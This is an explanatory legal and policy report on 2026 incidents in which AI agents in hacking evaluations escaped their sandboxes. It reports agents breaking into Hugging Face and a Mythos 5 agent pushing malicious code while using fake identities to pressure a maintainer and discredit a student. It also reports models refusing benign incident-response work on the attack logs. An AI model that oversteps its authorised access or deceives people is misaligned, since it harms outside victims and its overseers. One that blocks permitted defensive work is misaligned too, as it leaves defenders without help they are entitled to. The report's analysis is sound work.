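Hugging Face still had to work out what the agent had done and which credentials it had seen. Most of the roughly 17,600 logged actions had failed, and the few that succeeded were scattered among them. Reconstructing the agent's actions by hand was impractical, according to extracts from the forensic account in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

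The company first sent the material to commercial models through their APIs, which let a customer's software send requests to a hosted model. The requests contained real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the agent had used to control machines remotely. The providers' safeguards blocked them because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

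The July 16 disclosure did not name the models. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the forensic account published on July 27, identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work", according to the passage quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. This claim is narrower than the first disclosure's statement that using commercial models "did not work", and it suggests that the models accepted some requests.

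Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. One of the model's main uses was to decode data the agent had hidden. The agent had cut the data into chunks, scrambled them with a secret key and compressed them, so an ordinary text search of the logs missed most of it. But the agent had leaked the key in its own logs, and Hatagale credits GLM-5.2 with recovering both the key and the encoding scheme.

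Decoding the data with the key turned up four times as many exposed secrets as a plain search had, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most were access tokens, which work like temporary passwords. An investigator who missed them could have left the intruder with working credentials.

Hugging Face said that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. That claim compares AI with manual work and doesn't measure how much time the company lost to the refusals. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company's systems.

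### Why the safeguards blocked a defender

Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing or debugging malware, running hidden control channels, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving from one compromised machine to another | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
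| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, malware reverse engineering | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

Hugging Face's work belonged in the benign category because of its purpose, but much of the text it submitted came from activities in the prohibited and high-risk categories, which attack logs record. Decoding a disguised payload also requires a model to work closely with malicious code. A classifier that gives more weight to the code than to the reason for the request will tend to block the request.

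Anthropic's safety margin makes such blocks more likely, because a request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and says any blocks of benign work are likely to be false positives within the margin.

This explains how Fable 5 could refuse work that Anthropic wanted to allow, but it doesn't fully explain the refusals by Opus. Anthropic announced at Fable 5's launch that Claude Opus 4.8 would automatically answer requests that Fable's classifiers flagged (quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*). This fallback is of little use to a responder if Opus also refuses.

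Anthropic also said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such handover. That figure covers all users, few of whom submit thousands of attack commands, so it is almost no use for estimating how often incident responders get blocked.

Hugging Face has not said how many requests the safeguards blocked, and "a large part" could mean anything from a third of the work to nearly all of it. Several other gaps make the case harder to judge:

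- Accounts of the forensic report name "Opus" without a version number, and it is unclear whether separate classifiers stopped the requests or the models themselves declined.
- The first disclosure referred to "providers" in the plural, but the later account names only Anthropic's models. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, guessed before the names came out that OpenAI's models had refused as well. Nothing published since has confirmed that.
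- It is not known whether Hugging Face asked Anthropic to lift the blocks during the investigation, or how long it tried before switching.
- Nobody has published a comparison of GLM-5.2 and the Claude models on this log, so the refusals may or may not have cost Hugging Face a better analysis.

The account also comes from the victim. noze pointed out that no outside forensic team had confirmed it when it appeared.

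### Did any law forbid the analysis?

Federal law has no general ban on possessing exploit code or malware, and a company does not violate the CFAA by studying an attack on its own servers.

A few other laws do punish possession, mostly when the holder has a criminal purpose:

- The federal law on access-device fraud covers holding 15 or more stolen credentials, but only with intent to defraud.
- Maryland makes it a crime to possess ransomware with intent to use it on someone else's computer without authorization, and exempts research.
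- The federal Wiretap Act bans possessing devices designed primarily to intercept communications in secret, and prosecutors have applied it to phone spyware. It does not require intent to use the device, so on a strict reading it could reach an analyst who keeps spyware samples.

None of these fits a company examining a log to find out which of its own keys had leaked.

Export controls can apply when someone sends technical details about certain hacking tools abroad. The Commerce Department's rules exclude technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so they can permit this kind of investigation.

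Section 1201 probably didn't bar Hugging Face from decrypting the agent's payloads. Copyright can protect software, including malware, but US law requires a human author, and no human directed the agent's individual steps. Even if a person had written the malware, the security research exemption should cover the decryption, because Hugging Face owned or controlled the systems under attack.

Collecting the logs raises a harder legal question than analyzing them. According to the summary that Schneier reposted, Hugging Face was trying to stop the attack when it retrieved some of its evidence, the agent's logs, from the stranger's server that the agent had used as its base. The summary does not mention whether the server's owner agreed. The owner's permission would settle the matter, but the CFAA has no exception for victims who enter someone else's computer to recover evidence. Any legal risk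 came from accessing the server, and would have been the same whichever model read the logs afterwards.

#### Sending attack data to an AI company

Hugging Face could also have worried about handing attack data to another company. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other for a cybersecurity purpose, and bars lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. These indicators include information needed to describe or identify a method of exploiting a flaw, a malicious control channel or the harm an attack has caused.

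The act could cover a prompt that contains an attacker's commands, because an AI company is a private company and investigating an intrusion is a cybersecurity purpose. But Congress wrote the act with exchanges of threat intelligence in mind, and it does not mention AI models.

The protection would probably not cover everything in a raw log. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. A description of stolen data can count as an indicator, but a live password or a customer's file may not be needed to describe the attack. A responder who uploads the whole log without checking it would have a weaker claim to protection than one who removes such material first.

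The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November and, in early 2026, extended it to September 30, 2026. It was therefore in force when Hugging Face investigated the attack, and sharing that took place while it was in force stays protected. A company that wants protection for sharing after September 30 needs to check whether Congress has extended the act again.

Even fully in force, the act would not have prevented the refusals. It creates no duty to share information or to act on it, and it expressly leaves contracts and terms of service between private companies intact. Anthropic could lawfully receive all the threat indicators in the log and still decline to analyze them.

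#### Indirect pressure from the government

The government did influence the safeguards, though. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 after someone found a jailbreak. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Hugging Face started its analysis about two weeks later.

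About 100 security leaders had opposed the export controls, arguing that the ban disarmed defenders while GLM-5.2 filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). A month later, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. Willison thought the continuing threat of export controls had heavily influenced how much frontier models would help defenders.

That plausibly explains why Fable 5 was so cautious in July, since a company that has just had a model taken off the market has good reason to block too much. But it doesn't show that the new classifier caused these refusals, and Opus also refused some of the work.

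Hugging Face needed a model that would process the log, and it downloaded one. No statute forbade it from analyzing the log, and the threat of legal action was not stopping the work. A promise not to prosecute, or a promise by Anthropic not to sue, would have left the requests blocked.

### Later complaints about blocked security work

In August 2026, in *The safety penalty*, David J. Bianco of Cisco's threat research group, Talos, gave that name to the friction that arises when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work (Bianco, 2026). Bianco's examples were models that refuse to decode malware or explain a working exploit. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the work by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse them.

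Bianco wrote that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's first disclosure does not mention a delay, and Bianco does not say how long it was. Trying one set of models and then setting up another must have taken some time. The company said it finished in hours instead of days, which is compatible with a delay because the response could still have been much faster than manual work.

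The more useful part of Bianco's article is its advice that security teams track how often their models refuse work. Bianco also argued that teams should either keep a fallback ready or use a model that won't refuse. Published refusal rates would provide evidence missing from the Hugging Face case, because a team could tell whether it had hit a rare false positive or a block that would recur in every serious incident.

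By November, people who reverse engineer software for other reasons were making similar complaints. Users of Reverse Engineer Anything, an add-on for AI coding agents, had been examining the software in their televisions and 3D printers. *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) described a growing number of reports, collected by the news site 404 Media, that the agents were refusing to do this work. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had officially banned reverse engineering.

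When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to Fable or the newer Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code reruns the request on the older Opus 4.8 and keeps the session on that model until the user switches back. OpenAI instead locked some users' accounts for Codex, its coding agent. A responder could continue with a weaker model, with some loss of quality, but a locked account stops the work.

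These hobbyists were not responding to an attack, so their experience is only indirect evidence about defenders. It suggests that the classifiers react to the technique, since examining a television's software can involve the same steps as examining malware. The reports come from people who had trouble, so they do not show how many others worked without interruption.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce unnecessary blocks. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as the previous model's. If both claims hold for incident response, many of the earlier blocks were avoidable. But the reduction could come mostly from other kinds of requests, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5.2 would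 analyze a log like Hugging Face's.

### Hugging Face's own reply

Hugging Face wrote in its first disclosure that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It said it was passing its experience on to the providers, and advised other defenders to choose and test, before an incident, a model they can run themselves.

The attack supports the case for safeguards that block attack work. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production safety classifiers for the test, and the agent went on to break into another company. Such safeguards would be worth having even if they sometimes obstruct defenders, provided attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere.

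That condition is getting harder to meet. In September 2026, Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in the comparison, but its researchers also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

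Willison drew the opposite conclusion from the availability of such models, warning that restrictions on hosted ones may make people less safe. Blocking a hosted model hinders attackers less when they can download GLM-5.3 instead. It still denies them the strongest models, which matters as long as open-weight models remain behind. The case for safeguards therefore doesn't depend on blocking defenders, and under Anthropic's own categories, blocking incident response is an error.

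Hugging Face's advice also suits Hugging Face better than most companies. Its business is hosting open-weight models, and it had the hardware and staff to run one during the emergency. Most organizations do not, as Bianco noted. They need hosted models that will accept their attack data, which requires the provider to know who they are. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted defenders after the incident, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

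## Verified access to AI models for security work at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs that verify the identity of security workers and then relax some of the blocks on their models. These programs matter to defenders because approval can prevent refusals like those Hugging Face met in July 2026. However, the contract for this access leaves most of the legal risk with the defender.

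### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program is now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as incident response, malware analysis, sorting reported flaws and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. OpenAI says secure code review and threat modeling need neither tier.

Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but only Red reduces them on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Organizations with Red also get GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialized for security work, and can seek separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. An incident responder with Blue therefore has to choose between the strongest model with its ordinary blocks and a weaker one with fewer blocks. OpenAI is working to reduce refusals on the earlier Astra model for Blue users.

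Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that confirms a login. They must also turn on account protection that disables passwords and ordinary email recovery, so someone who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

Organizations go through a business check by the verification company Persona, then a review by OpenAI. For access to Red, they have to ask their OpenAI account representative and enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through one system the organization controls. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

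After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and people who use the Codex app must also switch it on before making a request. A responder might be blocked only because someone missed a setting. Some requests fail even when everything is set up correctly, because both tiers keep some safeguards.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched its program in April 2026 with a single level of access, and in October divided it into three tiers.

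| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and validating flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

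Every tier includes Claude Mythos, the line of models behind the public Fable versions, so an individual with Defense Access can do defensive work on Anthropic's strongest model with fewer blocks. OpenAI does not offer individuals this kind of access to its strongest model. Every Anthropic tier prohibits some activities, including denial-of-service attacks, so a tester can't use Claude to flood a client's website even at the client's request.

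**Data retention.** Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data to monitor for misuse. By default, its staff may also review requests that its automated systems flag. An incident responder who submits a raw log should assume that Anthropic will keep any passwords and customer records in it for a time. For internal work, organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can take part without data retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

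Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test the systems involved and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic says members of Project Glasswing, its earlier program for organizations that secure critical software, move into this tier without a new review for current models. Anthropic does not name any government agency in its guidance or say whether the government can veto an applicant.

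### What the customer agrees to

An organization that applies to OpenAI accepts an addendum to its ordinary contract. In August 2026, OpenAI published a version with these main terms:

- The customer guarantees that its application is "true and correct in all respects" and must report material changes.
- Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for legitimate, defensive and authorized work.
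- The customer is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved accounts and keys.
- OpenAI may take any action it thinks necessary "in its sole discretion", including suspending access without a refund.
- The customer indemnifies OpenAI, meaning that it covers OpenAI's losses, if a third party makes a claim over use that violates the addendum.

Suppose a company's tester goes outside the agreed scope and uses the model to break into a supplier's server. If the supplier sues OpenAI, the company has to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. This indemnity covers "any use" of the approved credentials that violates the addendum, so it might also apply when someone steals a key and uses it in an attack. It does not apply to work that complies with the addendum, or to government bodies that cannot legally agree to indemnify OpenAI.

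The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply to the addendum. This may change little for third-party claims, because OpenAI's business terms already exclude indemnities from the cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It matters more for claims by OpenAI itself, because a company that gives a wrong answer on the application could face a claim with no contractual cap. The person who signs the application vouches for it only to the best of their knowledge, but the company's guarantee has no such qualification, so even an honest mistake could be a breach.

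OpenAI also bans "cyber abuse", which its current guidance defines to include dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". That phrase resembles the CFAA's wording but may cover more. After *Van Buren*, a tester who scans a permitted server at a forbidden hour has probably not exceeded authorized access under the CFAA, but the same scan could break OpenAI's policy and trigger the indemnity. OpenAI has since retitled the application form *Request Daybreak Access*, and applicants should compare its terms with the August version before signing.

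Anthropic's general terms allocate risk similarly. According to ConductAtlas (2026), business customers indemnify the company against claims that arise from their inputs or from use that breaks its rules, individual users indemnify it for a breach or alleged breach of the consumer terms, and Anthropic can suspend access without liability for the interruption. Because an alleged breach is enough under the consumer terms, a researcher might owe money before anyone has proved a violation.

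Participants in the Cyber Verification Program also accept additional terms. In September, before the tiers existed, Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limited the relaxed safeguards to the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic could revoke or narrow the relaxation if the applicant's activity fell outside those uses. A vague application may therefore lead to disputes over what Anthropic approved.

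### Comparison with a bug bounty safe harbor

| | Bug bounty safe harbor | Verified access to a model |
|---|---|---|
| The company's promise | It will not sue, and it treats the testing as authorized | It will block fewer requests, with no guarantee for any particular one |
| Systems the user may test as a result | The company's own, within scope | None |
| Effect of an honest mistake | A good-faith effort to follow the rules is usually enough | It may breach the contract |
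| Claims by third parties | The tester bears them, though the company may confirm that it authorized the work | The user bears them, and may have to cover the AI company's losses too |

A safe harbor removes the owner of the tested system as a likely plaintiff. But with verified access, the AI company can also sue a user who breaks its terms, and the user may owe money to the company as well as to the victim.

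A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that OpenAI can't easily check whether a customer's test is authorized, while the customer can read the scope and call the client. Making the customer liable for unauthorized attacks gives it a reason to check. But unlimited liability threatens a five-person consultancy far more than a bank, even if both are equally careful.

Membership might indirectly help a researcher if a prosecutor later applies the Justice Department's charging policy, because an approved application that describes defensive work is further evidence of the researcher's purpose.

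These programs offer little to AI red teamers, who test the model itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the flaws it covers, subject to the company's discretion.

### Appeals after a refusal or suspension

In August 2026, OpenAI told applicants that verification "does not support retries or appeals". It now says that rejected applicants may try again if the verification process offers another attempt, but that support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) link to an appeals process for people penalized for breaking its rules. Someone accused of misuse could therefore have had a clearer route to a review than an applicant who failed an identity check.

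On August 19, people with Daybreak Blue began reporting that their access had disappeared without warning. OpenAI apologized, blamed a technical issue in its verification process and told them to verify again. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, several users wrote that they had tried and failed. One, who had used Blue for more than a month, said support staff could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another was locked out of the verification process after three attempts.

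The thread doesn't show how many people permanently lost access. OpenAI described the group as limited and didn't make clear whether it had approved some of them by mistake. Either way, people who relied on the model for their work had no one who could review their case. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user described similar trouble getting a failed check reviewed.

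Anthropic reviews its own decisions on access, blocks and flagged accounts. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic suggests that they provide stronger evidence. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier than they requested get that tier in the meantime. Approved users can report a mistaken block through a form, which Anthropic's staff review. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes how users whose accounts are flagged but not banned can appeal by proving their identity.

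### An independent researcher who needs to validate an exploit

A researcher working alone thinks they have found a flaw in a router they own. They want a working exploit so that the manufacturer will take their report seriously.

At OpenAI, this researcher can get Blue access, which should help them understand the flaw and assess its severity. But the model may then refuse to write the code that proves the flaw, because OpenAI lists exploit validation and development under Red. Individuals can't apply for Red, although a few have it as an exception.

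Anthropic is the better choice here. Its Defense Access is open to individual researchers and bug bounty hunters, and covers validating flaws. The researcher needs a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and should hear back in about two days. Exploit development falls under Red Team Access, but it is hard to separate from validation because researchers usually validate a flaw by writing an exploit for it. A short script that crashes the router seems safe to treat as validation, but a reliable tool that takes over any router of that model probably goes beyond it.

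The researcher might have a better chance applying as a company. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it was recently credited, under its own name, with finding a flaw listed in the CVE catalog, the standard public list of known vulnerabilities. Without such a credit or a formal accreditation, a small firm needs at least two certified testers, so someone working alone can't qualify that way.

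### A consultancy that tests clients' systems

A consultancy needs its client's permission for the attack, an access tier that covers the work, and the AI company's consent to use that tier for clients. Its staff might easily overlook the AI company's consent.

OpenAI lets organizations use Daybreak on systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization. But the standard program is restricted to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", so a consultancy that sells penetration tests would need to apply to the Daybreak partner program. One of that program's routes is for managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and, OpenAI says, "customers receive the outcome". OpenAI warns that an expression of interest guarantees neither a place in the program nor access to any model.

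Anthropic has a more defined procedure. The consultancy first qualifies for Red Team Access, which also requires background checks and devices that the firm controls. It then applies separately for each service it sells. Staff may use Claude on a client's systems, but the client can receive only finished work that staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on a service in about a week, but a new applicant, who must first qualify for Red Team Access, should expect to wait at least three weeks in total. A firm that starts serving clients without this approval can lose its place in the program.

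Even an incident response firm that needs only Defense Access would wait about nine days if both reviews met their targets, so it has to apply before a client calls for help.

The consultancy should also consider who pays if a client wrongly includes its cloud supplier's server in the scope, because testing that server may breach the AI company's terms. It could ask the client to guarantee that the client controls every system in the scope and to cover any losses if that is untrue.

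### Misuse, speed and cost

The companies mainly argue that the same model can help both attackers and defenders. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies direct access as the greatest risk, because it lets a malicious user steer the model toward an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm with it. This is why both companies make it hard to resell access but encourage security products that run the models in the background.

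Approvals can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reports a wait of a few days. Both cases date from the spring, when the program was new and had one level of access, so they are weak evidence of current waits for Red Team Access.

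Both companies offer subsidies that should reduce the number of defenders excluded by cost. Anthropic described its program as free to join, though users still pay for Claude, and it has committed $35 million in credits for open-source security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, power companies, local governments and other defenders with small budgets. It also reported 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces but not the number of rejected applicants, so the figure doesn't show how selective the program is.

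Helton thought Anthropic's vetting "wasn't exactly robust". Approval was supposed to leave ransomware blocked, but Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some for Helton afterwards. Although this was one user's test of an older model, it suggests that approval unlocked more than Anthropic intended. If so, the program's safety depended heavily on choosing the right people. OpenAI doesn't expect its own checks to stop all misuse, and uses them alongside other safeguards.

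Helton compared the programs to the rules that require banks to identify their customers and watch for unusual activity. Banks follow those rules because the law makes them liable for ignoring customers' crimes. Helton couldn't tell whether Anthropic was acting out of concern for safety or preparing a legal defense in case a victim sues.

### Who the programs leave out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the companies as a new power center that helps decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. This affects individuals most directly, since neither company lets them apply for its offensive tiers. People who work alone find many important flaws, and accountability is arguably easier to enforce when an account has one verified person behind it than when it has 75. The companies can answer that an organization has managers, controlled devices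 and money to lose.

Location also affects access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in some regions, and its guidance does not list them. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. A hospital's security team could therefore face a harder review because of its government's powers, even if nobody doubts the team itself. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. If an electricity company outside the United States applies for Specialized Access, the US government also takes part in the review. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible, including abroad.

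Contracts can also limit what members share with outsiders. In May 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer objected to contractual restrictions on warning others about urgent cyber risks, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic changed its rules so that participants in Project Glasswing could share key information outside the program.

Delay is the most serious problem for incident responders. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is fast for a vetting process, but the agent that broke into Hugging Face was inside for only about two and a half days. An individual applying to OpenAI in an emergency might have to buy a security key first. Teams that expect to need access can apply in advance, but a small clinic or town government may not learn that the programs exist until a model refuses to analyze its logs. Its quickest option may then be to hire a security firm that already has approval.

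## Evaluators whose AI agents attacked outside systems

Verified defenders get models with some blocks relaxed, but evaluators often test models with the blocks switched off. In July 2026, agents in two of these tests attacked people and companies that had not agreed to take part.

### OpenAI's test and the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, and it had switched off its classifiers to measure the models' full ability. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

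OpenAI could authorize attacks on practice targets in its own research environment, which it intended to isolate from the internet. It had no authority over Hugging Face's servers. Nobody told the agents to go there, but they inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to their exercises.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings, which matter legally because they show what its staff knew:

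- Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, added restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

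The agents were back on the internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a stranger's account on another company's storage service and broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20, told Hugging Face that day and made the incident public on July 21. It stopped the test and later shut down the experimental model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

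### The UK institute's test and the open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure hacking ability. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. As a trusted testing partner, it could switch off the developers' hacking classifiers. It also gave the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools. The developers' permission covered the use of their models but not attacks on anyone else.

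Agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations across 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the submission contained malware. The agent then used another fake account to try to discredit him. The maintainer did not accept the code.

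AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted. But the attacks had begun on July 25, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

Some of AISI's choices made the attacks more likely. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

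### Who accessed the computers, and without whose permission?

An AI agent cannot be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to show that a company or one of its employees accessed the computers through it. *AI Gone Rogue*, from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), cites two precedents. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a trial court let a CFAA claim proceed against a carmaker that had sent cars a software update with damaging side effects.

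Both cases show that a person can access a computer through software that acts without supervision. They are much less useful for judging intent, because Morris wrote his program to spread to other people's computers and Porsche meant its update to reach the cars, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents away from the internet.

The Hugging Face intrusion easily meets the other parts of the CFAA's ban on obtaining information. Hugging Face had not authorized the access, and finding login credentials on a public website does not give permission to use them. The agents obtained private code and data from computers that plainly affect interstate commerce.

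The AISI incident is a weaker case of unauthorized access. GitHub lets account holders propose changes to public projects, so the agent could submit its code without breaking in. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's activity violated its terms, but after *Van Buren* that alone may not violate the CFAA. Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, suggested that breach of contract might be the most immediate legal claim when an agent violates a platform's terms.

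The CFAA bans sending damaging code or attempting to send it. To apply that ban to the malicious code, a prosecutor would have to prove that someone at AISI intended the damage, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone did.

### Is recklessness or negligence enough?

Every CFAA offense based on unauthorized access requires the person to have intended that access. But Cohen and colleagues argue that switching off a capable hacking model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks could support a charge of recklessly causing damage.

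This theory has a serious weakness, because recklessness in that offense applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. A jury might decide that OpenAI was reckless to resume testing on July 7, but that would not prove that it intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The lesser offense of causing damage and loss also requires intentional access.

A prosecutor might instead try to attribute the agent's aims to the company, but no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. The evidence could also be hard to interpret. When AISI researchers replayed the incident in simulations, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the test, giving invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation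 of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

Negligence is not enough for any CFAA offense, so it is not enough for a civil claim under the statute either. The CFAA also rules out claims for negligent software design. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under the CFAA on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability, but they would face the same difficulty in showing intentional access.

Victims have a better chance with an ordinary state-law negligence claim, which Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* describes as the most likely basis for a lawsuit. They would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's warnings from May to July would be far more useful to Hugging Face in such a case than to a prosecutor bringing a CFAA charge.

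### What lawyers said in autumn 2026

In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey said of these incidents, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today." Bailey used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section and helped shape its policies on good-faith research.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, took a harsher view at a Senate hearing. He argued that if readers replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the Hugging Face hack, they would be reading something like an indictment with a confession. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of intent. An employee can form a criminal intent that the law may attribute to the employer, but no court has said the same of an AI agent.

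Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer at Rimon Law, thought repeated incidents would weaken the companies' defense. Kajunju said the first company whose agent broke into a stranger's systems could say it did not know this might happen, but other companies could no longer say so after several such incidents.

That argument depends on when a company learned about the earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems because an evaluation partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. One happened in January, but Anthropic discovered it only in August. The warnings OpenAI's staff saw before July 8 concerned internet access and OpenAI's own systems, so they do not prove that staff expected a break-in at another company. Any company that runs a similar test now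 will find it much harder to claim that it did not expect such a break-in.

Even then, Kajunju's argument may prove only that the evaluators knew an agent might escape, which is different from intending it to enter a stranger's computer. Kajunju acknowledged that applying the statute to these hacks could be complicated.

Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock its cage, though he was unsure whether the models were that dangerous (ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026)). The comparison fits a civil claim better than a hacking charge, because the tiger's owner didn't intend it to hurt anyone. Sokhansanj wrote in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (2026) that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. A federal bill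 would cover the operators of AI agents.

### Could the 2022 charging policy cover these tests?

The evaluators could qualify for protection under the Justice Department's policy without consent from Hugging Face or the GitHub maintainer, but the three parts of the policy's definition of good-faith research are harder to satisfy.

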